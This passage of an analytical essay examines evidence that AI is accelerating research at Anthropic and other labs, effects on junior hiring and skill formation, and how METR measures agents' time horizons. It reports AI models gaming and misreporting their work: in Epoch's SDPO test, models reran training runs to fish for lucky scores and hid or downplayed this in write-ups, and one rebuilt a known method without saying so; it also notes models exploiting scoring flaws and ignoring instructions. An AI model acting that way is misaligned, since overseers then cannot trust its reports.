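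Outsiders can still check part of the work by refitting the published scores, as dprkay did, and comparing them with the public index, as nostalgebraist did. Both checks support some acceleration at Anthropic, but they can't test the claim that AI caused most of it, or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence might not settle these questions, because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

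Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached any conclusion about that division, so dropping the check doesn't affect the estimate of speed.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says the comparison is with how fast the work would go without AI.

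METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

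The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled pace. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

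In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, which is a slightly stronger claim than the published numbers support. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, which METR says is possible, the same progress would be a smaller multiple of its best earlier pace.

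The August report's "below 2" and the November assessment's "about 2" conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compared the present with the past. If AI supplies 80% of the increase from 1 to METR's 1.9, research without AI would now run at about 1.18 times the old pace. The 1.9 is about 1.6 times that, which is below 2 on Anthropic's measure. Estimates had also been rising. Anthropic put the factor at well short of 2 in April, and Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

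### Clear tasks and messy work

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding covers only how fast the models are improving at well-specified tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that someone can grade consistently, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. Deciding whether a surprising result deserves another month of work is much harder to grade, so benchmarks mostly omit such decisions.

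AI may also progress at different rates on tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks whose answers are not. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so labs can train models most heavily on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had found might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that people infer much longer time horizons from index scores than AI labs measure. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

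If a model's horizon on real work were always a thirty-third of its benchmark horizon, both would double at the same time, and the gap wouldn't affect the acceleration factor. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. If the same is true at Anthropic, its index could be rising twice as fast while the models' usefulness for open-ended research rises by much less. The exact ratios are uncertain because the horizons Naam compares with the labs' figures are extrapolations.

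### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If a lab's overall progress doubled, its researchers' productivity would have to have risen by much more than that. Cotra points out that a model's capability depends on training methods as well as computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of a lab's progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to supply three times as much as before to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as labour. Under a simple production function that gives the two equal weight, research labour would have to become about nine times as productive to triple the contribution from methods.

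Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement between this average and the estimate surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents may be thinking only of tasks they give to Claude.

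Ten is also far above the uplift of about 2.5 that Thomas Kwa estimated for coding agents in July. The models have improved since then, and AI may now help with much more than code. If these changes don't explain the gap, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the index may overstate the speedup.

If the acceleration is real and AI caused most of it, the limited supply of chips has not yet cancelled out the gains from extra research labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because labour sped up while growth in computing power did not. Davidson still thinks a chip shortage could limit progress later. Reinforcement learning may also have caused part of the acceleration by making progress easier, which would make the acceleration weaker evidence of what extra labour can achieve.

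### Twice the pace with more staff

An acceleration factor measures how much faster a lab's models improve, whoever does the work. Suppose two labs both double their pace while their research staff grow by half. At the first, AI runs the experiments but people choose every one, so each additional researcher leads to more good experiments. At the second, agents choose and run nearly all of the experiments that matter, and the new researchers add little. Its staff might grow anyway because the lab has plenty of money, or because it hired for a need that the agents have since met. Both labs have an acceleration factor of 2, even though AI complements researchers at the first and is becoming a substitute for them at the second.

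METR's other findings suggest that in October 2026, AI at Anthropic is closer to assisting researchers than replacing them. Bot Mutiny reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". The researcher who now tries far more ideas is also describing assistance, but that doesn't show whether the lab wants more researchers or fewer.

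Separate figures for each stage of model training would help. METR didn't publish any for the acceleration or for AI's part in it. AI is probably replacing researchers at a stage if that stage has sped up the most, agents work there with little supervision, and the lab has stopped adding people to it. If the largest gains are where the lab is also adding researchers fastest, AI more likely complements them. A count of researchers that excludes engineers and other staff would also help. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to twofold a year, but METR has seen Anthropic's headcount data and could say whether that growth has slowed since agents arrived.

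Even those figures wouldn't show how much one more researcher adds, because labs send both people and computing power to their most promising projects. To find out, a lab could take teams that have asked for more of both people and computing power, and randomly give some an extra researcher and others the same amount of money to spend on agents. If the teams with the extra researcher made more progress over the next few months, people would still be the better use of the money. Otherwise, the lab would have a reason to hire fewer researchers.

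## Whether junior engineering goes first

If AI reduces a lab's demand for some of its staff, juniors look like the obvious candidates, and they already make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hires. The usual argument that they will go first has four steps:

1. Junior engineers mostly do well-specified tasks with results that are easy to check.
2. Agents are best at tasks of this kind.
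3. An agent takes up no more of a senior engineer's time than a junior does.
4. An agent also costs much less than a salary, so labs will want fewer juniors before they want fewer seniors.

So far the conclusion has held up better than the steps that lead to it.

### Junior tasks and junior jobs

The first step is more accurate for junior tasks than for junior jobs. Staff at Anthropic have seen a model finish a junior's week-long task in under a day, and still thought the model couldn't do the whole job. Even a beginner at a lab has to work out what a vague request means, notice when a result looks strange, and find the right person to ask about it.

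But a lab can need fewer juniors even if agents can't do the whole job. Suppose ten juniors each spend 70% of their time on clear, checkable tasks. If agents take over those tasks, the remaining work would fill only three full-time jobs. The lab could still keep all ten juniors if it has a use for much more of that remaining kind of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI may be taking over the checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners across the economy.

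### Skilled work that is easy to check

Agents are good at tasks with checkable results, but some of those tasks are very hard, and labs pay senior salaries to people who can do them. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes what happened to a test that Anthropic uses to hire performance engineers. Candidates have to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated AI chip, so a computer can score every solution exactly. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024.

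By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by handing the entire test to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score in that time by any candidate, who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude. Opus 4.5 also solved Hume's next problem, which came from one of the trickier optimisations in Hume's own work at Anthropic. It failed on puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions, but these no longer resemble the job much. People with unlimited time could still beat Opus 4.5 on the original test, but much stronger models have come out since.

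Performance engineers at Anthropic still had plenty to do when Hume was writing, and the company wanted more of them. Their work had moved towards difficult debugging, designing systems, finding ways to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume notes that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

The order in which AI takes over work may depend more on how easily a lab can check the result than on the seniority of the person who used to do it. Making a GPU kernel faster is senior work, but a timer and a few tests can check most of it. Finding out why a dashboard's numbers look slightly wrong may be a junior's job, yet nobody can confirm the explanation without understanding the data. If ease of checking decides the order, agents will take over the kernel work first. Juniors would still be more at risk on average, because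 seniors tend to give them the tasks that are easiest to check, but a senior with a narrow, measurable speciality would be at risk too.

### What supervision costs

The argument would hold with a weaker claim about supervision. Suppose a junior engineer costs a lab $5,000 a week and takes up three hours of a senior engineer's time each week, at $300 an hour, for a total of $5,900. An agent that did the same tasks for $500 a week would be cheaper as long as it took up less than 18 hours of the senior's time.

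That calculation assumes the lab can buy more senior time at $300 an hour. Anthropic's agents spend so much time waiting for people that senior attention may well be scarcer than that price implies. If an hour of it is worth $2,000 to the lab, the junior's total cost is $11,000, and the agent is cheaper only if it needs less than 5¼ hours. The scarcer senior attention is, the closer the argument comes to depending on its third step exactly as stated.

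The comparison also changes over time. After a year or two, a good junior needs much less help and can start supervising others, including agents. An agent may repeat a mistake in its next session unless somebody has written down the correction. But a better model may arrive within months and need less supervision on every task at once. A lab that expects this has less reason to wait for the junior to improve.

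### Beginners with AI

A good deal of research suggests that AI should make beginners more attractive to employers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reviews studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, and in all of them less experienced and less skilled workers tended to gain most from AI. Some trials of early coding assistants had similar results. An exception was a study of small-business owners in Kenya, where advice from GPT-4 improved results for high performers and worsened them for low performers.

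Suppose a junior builds four features a month and a senior builds eight for twice the pay, so both are equally good value. If AI raises the junior's output by 50% and the senior's by 10%, the junior now builds 6 and the senior 8.8. The lab then gets 36% more features per dollar of salary from the junior than from the senior, so it should want to hire more juniors relative to seniors.

This reasoning applies better to assistants than to agents. In most of those studies, a person still did the task, and the AI supplied some of the knowledge that beginners lacked. When an agent does the task, the person has to decide what to ask for and notice when the result is wrong. Experience probably helps more with that, so AI can shift from favouring beginners to favouring senior engineers as it becomes able to work alone.

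Junior engineers can direct agents too, but if each of them gets far more done, the lab may need fewer of them. They must also be able to check the agents' work. If a senior engineer has to reread everything a junior engineer's agents produce, adding the junior engineer does little to ease the shortage of senior attention.

### How labs still find beginners

One reason Hume gives for hiring people with little experience is that some turn out to be exceptionally good. Several of the highest-performing engineers on Anthropic's performance team came straight from an undergraduate degree. The hiring test revealed ability that their CVs would not have shown. Hume had avoided requiring specialist knowledge because people with good fundamentals can learn the specifics on the job.

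Even if agents can't replace juniors, AI could hurt them by making their ability harder to assess. Once Claude can match the best candidates on a test that allows AI, the test no longer separates a brilliant graduate from an ordinary one who pasted in the question. Employers without a good test may rely more on past work, which favours experienced candidates. Hume's puzzles solve the problem for now, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, but Hume wondered how long the puzzles would keep working.

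Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny has said Anthropic likes generalists because they have context beyond engineering. A graduate can be a generalist, so this preference needn't exclude juniors. But it does make it harder to get hired for being good at one narrow kind of coding, which is how many engineers have started.

### Young workers outside the labs

If the argument is right, young people in ordinary jobs that AI can do should also be losing ground. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford looked for this in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time, each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks.

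Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, but there would have been about 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% gap because 89 is 19% below 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

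Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%. This is some evidence against the idea that only checkability matters, since older workers presumably do some of the same checkable tasks. But demand for one senior speciality could fall without showing up in the data for an occupation as broad as software developer.

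The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them, which resembles the pattern at Anthropic. Base pay hardly changed either, though the data exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a lab engineer's pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude in them. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in how often users hand over a whole task. There was no such fall where users more often work through the task with Claude, and this collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. They consider this their most direct evidence about the mechanism, and it fits the difference between assistants and agents.

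They also suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks teach, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Entry-level employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But those occupations also require the most education, and once they controlled for education, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

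### How much of the gap is due to AI

None of this proves that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it does. Critics pushed back as soon as the first version came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Interest rates are one rival explanation, because American rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT arrived. But allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap has kept growing since rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or computer jobs, so a correction after overhiring in technology can't explain all of it.

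Education is a bigger problem. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, this adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. But if graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

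Exposed jobs did much better than other jobs early in the pandemic, but they had lost that advantage by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but young workers in exposed jobs kept falling behind for another three and a half years.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. In a large Census Bureau survey, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. This matters for labs because their work is much closer to these industries than to schools or hospitals, which account for most of the discrepancy.

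### Studies that find little or nothing

CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, Statistics Canada economists found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or led more people to leave or lose their jobs. They used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, and compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026.

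Among Canadians aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% to 3.3%, a drop of about 18%. In the jobs where AI is most likely to replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%, a drop of about 6%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were replacing junior workers first.

This is good evidence that something other than AI has hurt young Canadians. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth. This is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because whatever depressed hiring in shops and restaurants could hide a smaller effect of AI on office jobs. The age range also includes teenagers, who rarely compete for engineering jobs.

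The hiring rate for coding-intensive jobs, which are more relevant to the labs, fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. Mehdi points out that it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones, while the rate at which workers lost or left their jobs remained about the same in both. But they measured the change since 2019, so part of it may have come before generative AI.

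Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. In a study of American survey data, Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But someone who never gets a first job as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer in these data, and may go back to university or take other work. When Anthropic's researchers looked at new jobs, they found that 22- to 25-year-olds had become 14% less likely to start one in an exposed occupation than in 2022. The fall was barely statistically significant, and there was none among older workers. Other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

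AI has more likely than not reduced hiring of young people into some office jobs, though probably by less than 19% across the economy. The effect could be larger at a lab, where staff have better agents and use them far more. But labs are also growing much faster than most employers, which tends to increase hiring.

### What people learn when AI helps

Junior engineers become senior partly by doing the tasks that agents now do. Shen and Tamkin ran a randomized trial to test whether people still learn when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask for help from a chat assistant that ran GPT-4o, could see their code, and could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the two tasks and was told to work as fast as possible, then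 took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. AI didn't make people significantly faster either, because some asked it as many as 15 questions or spent over 30% of the available time writing prompts. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them themselves.

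How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who delegated all the coding finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. But there were six patterns of use among only about 26 people, and they chose for themselves how to work, so the best learners may simply have been more curious.

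Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the trial proves, as many readers assumed, that AI makes people slower and dumber. It doesn't prove that. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show what people would have learned over a year. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less, so few of them were juniors. The assistant was also a chatbot that has long been out of date. The result is still worrying for labs, because checking an agent's work involves a lot of debugging.

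Results from other fields suggest that an AI tool's design affects how well people learn with it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,000 school students practised mathematics. Those who used ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures. A lab could similarly have junior engineers write some code themselves and have an agent criticise it. They would finish less work that week, so a manager under pressure might not allow it.

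### Where the next seniors would come from

If companies stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run short of seniors. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that this risk makes AI different from earlier automation such as cash machines and office software, which took over particular tasks but left people other ways into the occupation. AI often takes over the work that beginners do, which is also how they learn.

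*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts. The best experts each teach several beginners, so good practice spreads and the economy grows. Better automation of entry-level work raises output immediately. But if it also moves beginners away from the best experts, growth slows and people can end up worse off, even if no junior jobs disappear. This might happen at a lab if a leading researcher replaced four juniors with forty AI agents and the juniors moved to other teams.

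No single company has much reason to prevent a shortage. A lab may spend years training a junior and then lose that person to a competitor, and it can hire seniors from elsewhere without training anyone. Frontier labs can pay more than almost anyone, so they would probably feel the shortage last. Anthropic's workforce study, as quoted by Token Runner, says employers' efforts need to be combined with government policy on retraining and income support.

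The shortage would also take a long time to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior engineers and 5% of them leave each year. Juniors take eight years to become seniors, and half drop out on the way. The industry then needs to hire 100 juniors a year to keep the number of seniors constant. If it cuts this to 33, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for eight years, then falls to about 730 over the next ten.

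Because of this delay, the labs could reply that agents may be able to do senior work before the shortage arrives. If so, training more juniors now would prepare them for jobs that won't exist. Anthropic's employees expect AI to be doing most of their work by 2030, well before a graduate hired today would become senior in this example.

The reply is plausible given how quickly the models are improving, but even a small error in it could cause trouble. If agents take over most senior work but still need an experienced person for the last part, experienced judgement becomes more valuable just as fewer people are acquiring it. A lab that discovers this in 2034 can start hiring juniors again, but under the same assumptions its first new seniors would be ready in 2042. Hiring some extra juniors now would reduce that risk and cost little by comparison, at least for a company that already spends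 billions of dollars on chips.

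## Whether senior research can be taken over

Labs that hire few juniors need agents to learn senior research before they run short of experienced people. Senior researchers choose questions, invent methods, design experiments, interpret results and direct other people's work. In 2026 several groups tested agents on parts of this job. The agents could do the engineering and some of the experimental reasoning, but they rarely produced an idea or a paper that experts thought good enough.

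### Choosing questions

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, so it is close to choosing a research question. Most research ideas from people are not much good either, so it would help to know how many of their colleagues' ideas METR staff would call useful.

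Epoch AI tested models on a set of tasks from its own work, including planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That average also covers very different tasks, such as graphic design, so it doesn't measure planning alone. In November, the successors to these models still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

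OpenAI and Anthropic describe the division of work between people and AI differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. The two accounts may be compatible if most of these decisions are small. For example, a researcher might make the most important decision, which problem to work on for the next three months, and let Claude make the 50 later choices about what to try. The researcher would then have made about 2% of the decisions.

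### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the most direct test of whether agents can invent, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI picked a recent method by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage that improves a model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access.

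Epoch compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the human gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, while Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Sol's result would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch lowered it to 15% by comparing scores after similar amounts of time and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Sol seems to have achieved even this much by copying methods it already knew.

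Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns.

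A senior researcher who can't trust a write-up has to check the experiments behind it, which takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. The write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised it, so Epoch could not use them to test whether a model would have invented the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so agents had trouble both coming up with a good idea and implementing it.

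The test covers a single method, which Epoch chose after it had already succeeded. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet wouldn't have discovered anything as good as SDPO either. The agents' failure to match a notable human success on demand therefore doesn't show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, reached a similar conclusion with a task in which agents repeatedly try to improve a score. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful techniques all resembled published ones. Much useful human research also recombines known techniques, so agents could contribute a good deal without inventing fundamentally new ones. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller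 model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt.

### Designing experiments and interpreting results

Agents do better at planning experiments when the question has a definite answer. Jack Clark's newsletter describes a test in which an agent gets a sample of unknown material, a program that simulates how heat moves through it, and the data from one heating experiment. The agent can design four more experiments, and then has to estimate three of the sample's thermal properties, give the uncertainty of those estimates, and predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make.

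The simulator may be wrong without the agent knowing. For instance, the real sample might lose heat through its sides, which the simulator leaves out. The agent has to notice that the results don't fit and work out whether the data or the simulator is wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, though the Claude 5.5 models recovered at their highest reasoning setting. Experienced researchers do something similar when they investigate a strange training result, so this is good evidence that the best models can now do part of that work.

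People outscored models in METR's test of judging philosophical arguments. An argument can be bad even if no calculation would reveal a mistake in it. Much of a senior researcher's reading of results requires similar judgment, because a result can be correct and still not be worth following up.

### A project from start to finish

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. The team took two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents worked in general-purpose software, adapted as little as possible to the task. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

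The agents did all the engineering on both projects, and the original authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the complete logs to learn why and found recurring failures, including agents ignoring their instructions. They saw the same failures when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

Two papers are a small sample, and leading conferences reject most papers by people too. Reviewers who have spent months on a question may also prefer their own way of answering it. But these reviewers were unusually well placed to spot a weak argument even when the code was competent, and the researchers published the reviews and logs so that others can check them. In these projects, agents took over the work of a research engineer but did not produce what a lab would want from a research scientist.

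### Directing others

Agents can work together in very large numbers. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used about 10,000 of them for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But people had set the goal, and a computer could check whether the agents had reached it. None of these tests required an agent to manage people, but a research lead also has to decide whose project gets scarce chips, notice when a colleague is stuck, and talk a team out of an idea it likes.

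People at the labs still direct the agents, and the agents' work can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs, which would be $5.75 million over 250 working days. If better direction cut that bill by a tenth, it would save the lab $575,000 a year, so costly agents can make a good senior researcher more valuable.

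That may not protect many senior jobs, though. If agents do everything except choose questions and judge results, each senior researcher can direct many more projects, but a shortage of chips limits how many projects a lab can run.

### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasts of when agents will do such work start from METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success. The curve can be written as

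P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 10 hours.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

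The people METR times also start with no knowledge of the project, so they take about as long as a new employee or contractor would. Someone who has worked on the same system for years might do the task much faster. A one-week time horizon therefore represents much less than a week of a senior researcher's work.

According to Understanding AI, horizons grew from tasks that take a programmer about two seconds with GPT-2 to tasks of around three hours with GPT-5. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra had reached about one working week by November 2026, and that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month (160 hours) in mid-2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in summer 2028. Understanding AI had expected month-long tasks in 2028, assuming that horizons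 would double every six or seven months.

### Why horizons are getting hard to measure

METR's tasks have become too short to measure good models well. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were that long. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, since having three experts attempt a month-long task costs three months of expert pay, and some of them may fail. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

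Estimates were already very uncertain for shorter time horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates become less reliable when models exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR reviews suspicious runs by hand, and in June it found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs.

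METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. An error of that size would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92.

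Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans also don't make it equally harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time for AI time horizons can hide changes in how fast the models are improving.

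The largest uncertainty is how far these results apply to messy research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's own work, less than a tenth of METR's figure. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's researchers know their systems well and would finish the same task faster than METR's newcomers. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the mix of tasks differs from METR's.

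Naam's comparison of benchmark-based horizons with the labs' own figures supports the same conclusion. Naam also finds that *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measure internally at 80% success.

The same data, which OpenAI published in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), suggest that agents may take over some research work before they can do all the engineering. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, where spotting signs of trouble takes some research judgement. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), which is engineering work. A lab could therefore still need experienced inference engineers after it has stopped needing people to watch its training runs.

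### Why research taste might go last

Research taste is hard to train because feedback is slow. A model learning to code can test a program and find out within minutes whether it works. A researcher who picks a direction may wait a year to find out, and even then can't see what would have happened with another choice. Newsroom America cites choosing a research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

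A model would also have few examples to learn from. A lab that makes 20 major bets a year will have only 100 after five years, and its methods may have changed too much by then for the early bets to be relevant. A coding model can practise on far more than 100 tasks in a day.

A wrong decision in senior research can also do much more damage than a wasted small experiment, which loses the lab a few dollars. If an agent picks the wrong method for the next main model, the lab could lose months of work on most of its chips. Managers may therefore keep the final decision even after agents become slightly better at it, because they need to see a long record of good choices before they trust an agent with so much.

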